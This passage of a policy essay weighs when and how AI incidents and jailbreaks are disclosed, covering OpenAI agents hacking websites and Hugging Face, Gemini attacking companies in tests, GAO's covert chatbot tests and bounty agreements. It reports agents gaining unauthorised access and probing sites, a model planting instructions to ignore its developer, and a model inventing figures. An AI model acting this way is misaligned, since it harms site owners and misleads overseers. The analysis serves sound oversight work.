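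Published incidents also give buyers, courts and legislators evidence. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Australia's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. The intrusion took place on 18 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. By early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer was describing new monitoring that would let staff stop training if a model misused the internet, according to a news report from the Australian parliament that Willison quotes.

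A court deciding whether a developer was careless would want to know what the developer's staff noticed and when. OpenAI's chronology partly shows this. A buyer comparing products would care more about how often such behaviour occurs and under what conditions, and neither the buyer nor the court needs to be able to reproduce the attack.

Finally, incidents can change what a developer does next. By 26 August, OpenAI had paused some training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The incidents might have led to these decisions without publicity, so publication deserves only part of the credit. Publication also let outsiders judge whether the response was adequate. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on monitoring models' reasoning, but Fortune (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI researchers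 and outside experts that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### The GTG-1002 report

Critics said Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that used Claude, gave defenders too few technical indicators to act on, the opposite of the usual complaint about publishing. Indicators are traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that other organisations can look for in their own records. TheBlaze reports that Anthropic did describe in general terms how the attackers had deceived the model, and that it argued AI agents are the best defence against such attacks.

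The critics have a strong case. Indicators are among the parts of a report least useful to a new attacker, because they identify the equipment used in one campaign but don't show how to run another. Without them, an organisation that feared being targeted would learn that the danger was real but have little to search for. Outsiders would also find it harder to check Anthropic's claims about how much of the work its model did.

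One reason to keep indicators private, at least for a time, is that publishing them shows the original attackers what to change, and skilled groups can replace their equipment quickly. A company can instead give the indicators to known victims and the authorities. Anthropic did something similar after the 2026 incident with the malicious package, when it gave them to the team that runs the affected software registry. But private sharing misses targets that nobody has identified, and a developer may not know every target of an espionage campaign because attackers can use other tools for part of the work.

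Outsiders had much more information after the attack on Hugging Face. The victim, the developer and independent investigators each published an account, so readers could compare them.

### What silence costs

Silence about one incident can make another look isolated. The agents stopped using the German wiki on 22 June, after leaving nearly 18,000 posts. NDTV, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks before independent researchers made them public on 4 September. If so, OpenAI probably knew about them when it released its August report on Hugging Face. Readers of that report could reasonably have thought that the agents' worst behaviour outside the company was limited to one attack and a few related intrusions.

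The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had found nothing else as severe or large as the attack on Hugging Face, and promised a new framework for reporting such behaviour. Even if that is true, many smaller incidents are still evidence of a tendency. Site owners also had reasons to want to know about the incidents. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that the US Department of Education heard on 25 September about a failed hacking attempt on 17 June, 100 days earlier. Investigators have not confirmed whose agents were responsible.

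Organisations also repeat mistakes when information doesn't reach the people who could prevent them. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the message board in May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know about it. They accidentally cleared the board while repairing the system, and tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built a new board. An effective internal report would have been enough to prevent this, but publishing the failure lets other companies check whether they could make the same mistake.

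A developer that decides alone what to disclose can also judge in its own favour. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during Irregular's tests in May, but disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google argued that the incidents didn't need disclosing because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Anthropic had warned other developers about Irregular's tests by then, so Google's silence probably did those developers little harm. But it kept evidence about Gemini from the public, including evidence that the model had stopped when it should.

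Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. That fairly describes the misconfigured test, but in one incident the model continued attacking after recognising that the target was real. Readers can question Anthropic's judgment because it published that fact. A company can also leave out something important without intending to hide it, as Anthropic did when its first review missed a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September.

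### Whether summaries or confidential reports are enough

Much of this benefit doesn't require a full public report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates what an incident report should include from what developers should keep for investigators who ask, such as activity logs and information about the agent's tools. Publication could be divided the same way, with a public summary and confidential access to the records for a few people. The table applies this division to the benefits described above.

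| Who would act | What they need to know | Whether a confidential report could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The product, the harm and what data was involved | Rarely, because there are too many of them |
| Organisations running agents | The general cause and what the agent could access | Only if the developer knows who they are |
| Other developers | The general cause, the type of test and any shared contractor | Usually, if somebody tells all of them |
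| Victims | Dates, affected systems and traces to look for | Yes, once somebody has identified them |
| Courts and legislators | Severity, frequency, and what staff knew and when | Yes, but they may not know to ask |
| Buyers | Severity, frequency and the conditions in which it happened | Only large buyers that can demand it |
| Critics of the next release | The model's behaviour and what the developer has changed | Chosen reviewers can advise, but without public pressure |

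None of the benefits of publication requires a working prompt or attack code. Confidential reports work best when a few identifiable organisations must act, as when OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw. They don't work for the owner of an obscure wiki, because the developer and the owner may both be unaware there is anything to report. Public summaries can reach such owners if the summaries include traces.

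The reliability of a summary also depends on who writes it. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a good test of giving outsiders confidential access. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, spoke to nine researchers and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their report gave the public a detailed account of the agents' conduct, and they could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions.

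But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The agreement excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. Within two weeks, other people had found part of that pattern on public websites. The investigators had also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although agents running that model had joined the attack. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

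Confidential access is a good substitute for publishing the technical record only if investigators can set their own questions and publish their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes as well, which could take weeks or months. It suggests narrower early investigations so the public gets the basic facts sooner.

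## What is withheld now, from whom and for how long

If nobody can patch a flaw, the people keeping it secret need some event other than a patch to end the embargo.

### Ending an embargo without a patch

A fixed date is the simplest substitute. Everyone knows it in advance, and a developer can't delay publication by failing to act. But whoever sets the date has to guess whether attackers will have the method by then. In the exposure model, if attackers take two years on average to find a flaw, the probability that one of them has the method after three months is only 12%, so publishing after 90 days would usually give them a method they didn't have. If they take one month on average, the probability is 95%, and further secrecy would protect very little. The probability reaches 50% after about 17 months in the slow case and three weeks in the fast one.

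An embargo could instead end when a second person reports the same method, as Jacob Bachmeyer suggested for open-source software, but this works only if somebody compares the reports. If two researchers send the same jailbreak to different developers, and each has promised to tell nobody else, the duplicate may go unnoticed. Attackers don't file reports, so a lack of duplicates is only weak evidence that nobody else knows the method.

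Once a method is public, there is much less reason to keep an official account of it secret, and defenders will want to know whether the public version is genuine. But when *Fortune* put the central idea of the Fable 5 technique in a headline, most readers still didn't have the researchers' exact steps, and publishing them would have helped attackers further. A leak therefore justifies releasing only as much detail as has leaked. However, such a rule lets an impatient finder end an embargo by leaking the method anonymously.

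Retiring a model can end an embargo only if the model is hosted and its successors don't share the flaw. Retirement can also take longer than expected if the developer keeps the old model running for some business customers.

Periodic review means asking every few months whether the reasons for secrecy still hold. A reviewer can consider duplicate reports, leaks, retired models and new open-weight models with the same capability. The main risk is that renewing an embargo is easier than ending it, especially if the reviewer works for the developer whose model has the flaw. It would help to have an outside reviewer and a rule that the details become public unless the reviewer gives a written reason to keep them secret.

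Periodic review seems the best of these options, because each of the others leaves out something a reviewer could consider. It also takes the most work, so it is probably worthwhile only for techniques and working prompts. A flaw's existence and severity rarely need to stay secret long enough to require a review.

### The GAO tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four of the most widely used AI platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bomb and two to one about the electricity grid. Every platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing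 requests or removing information, but investigators got past them with common techniques.

GAO dated the report 16 October and, according to MeriTalk, released it on 18 November. It disclosed that the safeguards had failed, how serious the results were and the general cause, but withheld the prompts and the methods for getting past the safeguards. It also called the platforms A to D in its detailed findings, so readers know that all four failed but not which one produced which plan. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* gives GAO's reason, that disclosure could help other people reproduce the experiments.

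This is a good reason to withhold the prompts. It is a weaker reason to withhold the techniques if they were as common as GAO says, although a list of the ones that worked would still save attackers time. It hardly applies to the platforms' names, because an attacker who knows that all four failed gains little from learning which one produced which plan. Fairness is a better reason for withholding the names. GAO ran one test on each platform, and it agreed with Anthropic that the tests were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons. Naming the platform that planned a bombing would have suggested a ranking that GAO had no evidence for.

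Developers needed more detail than the public, and it isn't clear that they got it quickly. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO tested the platforms without the developers' knowledge. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. But Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes an October letter, written about six months after the tests, in which Anthropic was still asking for any additional detail that would let it reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. If Anthropic lacked information it could have used, the delay didn't protect anyone.

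All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI reran the prompts behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI said that it had strengthened its moderation and that the paid American accounts GAO used carried less risk than free or foreign ones.

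Outsiders can't check these claims without the prompts. GAO could help without publishing them by repeating the tests every few months and reporting how many attempts still succeeded. It would also have to withhold some prompts from the developers, who could otherwise train a model to refuse those prompts without making it much safer.

Two of the companies' objections concern how much the models added to what someone could already do. Anthropic complained that GAO had no baseline showing what somebody could achieve without a model. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from what investigators had added. MeriTalk confirms that investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the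 plans. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event.

GAO's tests are therefore good evidence that common techniques could defeat all four platforms' safeguards in spring 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how much an attacker would gain, which anyone deciding how long to keep the prompts secret would need to know.

### What bounty programmes ask finders to sign

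OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay outside researchers for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms. Anthropic's participants may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

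Under these terms, the finder of a jailbreak would still need permission to mention it even after Anthropic had blocked it completely. The usual argument for an embargo is that attackers could use the information before the fix arrives, so it can't justify secrecy after the fix.

The agreements also don't clearly allow a finder to tell other developers. This is a serious problem if the jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the first developer can protect its own users while the others don't know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the terms protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

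Overly strict terms may also drive people away from private reporting. Users of the technology forum Hacker News criticised OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5, saying participants had no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. One wrote that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask", though the subject interested them. Researchers who refuse to sign sometimes publish their jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic has written that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

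Anthropic has more open rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The reporting programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company made it more open because of outside pressure after the government suspended Fable 5, rather than because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous.

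The subject matter could justify part of the difference, since far more people have a legitimate use for the details of a cyber jailbreak than for those of a biological one. That is a reason to keep the biological prompt secret, but it doesn't explain why a finder can't tell another developer about the jailbreak or disclose a year later that it existed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal roughly follows this distinction. They would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, and could notify governments and other affected developers. For a flaw without a fix, only the set period can end the embargo on the general description. The proposal sets no release date for the prompts, which seems right when they concern biological weapons.

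They also object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often using unpublished criteria. Developers have an incentive to assign low grades, since they want to say that their models withstood testing. They suggest that developers publish the criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer's leadership overruled the expert, the decision would appear in published statistics. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is a first step towards shared criteria.

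Fear of lawsuits may make the problem worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a developer's record of its models' risks might help plaintiffs prove negligence. If so, a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report. This is a plausible reason why some researchers' reports go unanswered, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason.

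In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. It would accept reports all year, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. It could notice when two people report the same method, which separate confidential programmes can't do. Its embargo would give developers "reasonable time to fix" a flaw, so it would still need a rule that doesn't depend on a fix to cover jailbreaks that keep returning in new forms.

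### What the existing reporting channels allow

Most developers don't offer even a restrictive programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that SpaceXAI and Meta, like Google, exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they have. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

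Systems for reporting AI flaws often allow public disclosure or coordinate with other organisations, but don't do both. Three databases of AI flaws and incidents (AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC) allow disclosure without coordinating. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, coordinate but have no provision for disclosure. A researcher who wants the affected developers to hear first and the public later may therefore have to file several reports, on forms with between seven and 53 fields.

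The survey lists both Anthropic and OpenAI among the organisations that allow public disclosure, but it examined their programmes for reporting security vulnerabilities. The strict agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise apply to the companies' biological bounties. A researcher could therefore reasonably misunderstand what a company's disclosure policy covers. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that some of the channels existed.

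Recipients of a flaw report don't pass it on by default, so the finder has to work out who else is affected and tell each of them. The FLARE-AI form can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, including CERT/CC. This makes it easier to warn everyone affected by a jailbreak that works on several models, but the recipients still decide whether to act and what to publish.

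### OpenAI's deadlines

Developers also have to decide when to disclose what their own models have done. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for this, along with six reports of previously undisclosed incidents.

OpenAI doesn't require a fix before publication. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says the company designed the framework to publish reports faster, even if it hasn't fully solved the behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a report can appear before OpenAI has investigated the problem or acted to mitigate it. Previously, the company often waited until it could combine several incidents in one report or include them in a new model's documentation.

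Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve other organisations, have no fixed timetable (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). An employee whose request for disclosure is refused can take it to senior leadership.

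The six incidents show how much faster disclosure could be. The earliest happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. In another, an unreleased model put instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In a third, a model searched public code for exposed access keys to get some earnings figures, failed, and made the figures up. Accounts like these help other developers look for the same behaviour and contain almost nothing an attacker could use.

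The deadlines don't apply to the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, the attack on Hugging Face would have had no deadline because it would have required a large investigation. There is good reason to delay the details of such an attack, since the victim may still be repairing its systems, but that reason doesn't apply to a short notice. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, as it did in July for the Hugging Face attack. It could therefore commit to a deadline for the notice and leave the timing of the details open.

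OpenAI also decides which incidents to disclose, and warns that the six reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. To judge the size of the problem, a buyer or regulator would need to know how many incidents staff flagged and how many the company chose not to publish.

OpenAI says that the industry had no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company had already signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The code differs from such a standard, because many misaligned actions cause no serious harm and the code's reports go to regulators. Still, deadlines for reporting AI incidents existed before OpenAI set its own.

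### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't require developers to publish these reports, and officials have to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in them.

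Developers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Once they become aware of an incident, the code gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days to report a death. The Next Web reports that the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm.

A developer has to send the first report whether or not a fix exists, but a fix can affect what follows. Under the code, the developer updates the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days. It isn't clear whether an incident is resolved when the developer has stopped a group of agents but can't remove the tendency that caused it. If the tendency has to be removed first, the updates could continue for years. That would be a form of periodic review, but by regulators,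 who might never consider what to tell the public.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also send reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that combines and anonymizes the incidents.

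New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will issue its own annual reports. Developers have to publish their safety plans but can redact them, for example to protect public safety or trade secrets. As in California, the duty to report an incident doesn't depend on whether a fix exists.

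The deadlines in these laws apply to a narrow range of incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover the incidents in which OpenAI's agents misused other people's websites. California's definition, for example, would rarely include agents leaving messages on an abandoned wiki. It covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

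A jailbreak that a researcher finds without hurting anyone wouldn't qualify either. The laws cover incidents, so they leave the disclosure of vulnerabilities almost entirely to developers and the people who find them. Johnston wants legislators to expand the current laws because he thinks voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

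Even when a law applies, the information mostly goes to officials, not the public. An annual total with the names removed won't help the owner of an affected website or a company choosing between two models. The arguments for secrecy don't justify withholding this much, since attackers would learn very little from a public entry giving the developer, date, severity and general cause.

The best argument for keeping reports confidential is that developers may be more candid with a regulator if they know their reports won't be published. Developers have to judge whether a borderline incident meets the legal definition, and the fear of lawsuits that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe would make them more cautious about reporting it. Delaying publication might address this concern better than permanent secrecy. A regulator could, for example, publish a short entry for each incident after two months,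 which would give the developer time to investigate and warn any victims.

### Six examples

The case for secrecy is strongest for a universal biological jailbreak of a well-defended hosted model, but the public can still learn that somebody found one and how long it took. It makes sense to give the developer a few weeks' notice first, because announcing that a particular model is weak could attract attackers to it. But a finder can't assume that dangerous groups know nothing about jailbreaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in it.

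When a narrow cyber jailbreak produces only what other models can also produce, the comparison between models is the most useful thing to publish. A fixed deadline for releasing the technique is reasonable in this case, since publishing too early should do little harm.

A notice about a backdoor in released weights has to cover altered copies as well as the original file. Compressing or retraining the model changes the file's fingerprint but may not remove the backdoor. The notice should therefore name the original model and explain how operators can find out whether their model is derived from it.

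After an agent leaves its test environment, the developer can publish a short notice within days and traces of the agent's activity soon afterwards. If the agent used flaws in other companies' software, the developer should withhold the details until those companies have fixed them.

Criminals can already clone voices easily, so a case of voice-cloning fraud may involve no secret method to protect. The bank or the police can describe how the fraudster made contact, what the fraudster asked for and which check failed. These details help customers recognise the next attempt and help other banks change their procedures. The victim's identity and the recordings should stay private for the victim's sake, even if criminals could learn nothing from them.

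The table shows the approach best supported by the arguments in each case. The withholding periods are rough judgments because nobody has good data on how quickly attackers rediscover most of these flaws.

| Example | What to publish, and when | What to share privately, and with whom | What to do with the remaining details | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal biological jailbreak of a hosted model | Its existence, its severity and the time needed to find it, after about a month | The technique, at once, with all developers whose models may be affected and with government testers | Review the technique every three months; keep the prompts and harmful answers secret indefinitely | Attackers already have an equally good method, or the developer ignores the report |
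| Narrow cyber jailbreak that other models can match | The general cause and the test results for each model, at once | The exact prompts, with the developer | Release the technique after 30 to 90 days, with or without a fix | The jailbroken model is better than the alternatives at harder tasks |
| Backdoor in open weights | The affected files, how to recognise altered copies and where to get a clean one, after giving hosting platforms about a day to act | The trigger, with hosting platforms and security teams | Keep the trigger secret while vulnerable copies are in use | Attackers already know the trigger, so operators need it to block attacks |
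| Removable safeguards in open weights | What the model can do without its safeguards and roughly how hard they are to remove, as soon as known | The method, with the developer | Leave the method out unless researchers need it for better defences | The developer hasn't released the weights and can still fix the problem |
| Agent that left its test environment | A short notice within days; the general cause, dates and traces within weeks | Software flaws, with the companies that can fix them; full logs, with independent investigators | Release the technical steps once the software flaws have patches | An outsider caused the behaviour with a prompt that others could copy |
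| Fraud with widely available voice cloning | How the fraud worked, what it cost and how to recognise it, at once | The victim's details and recordings, with the police and the bank | Keep the victim's identity private unless the victim agrees | The criminals found a new way past a check that other banks still use and could fix |
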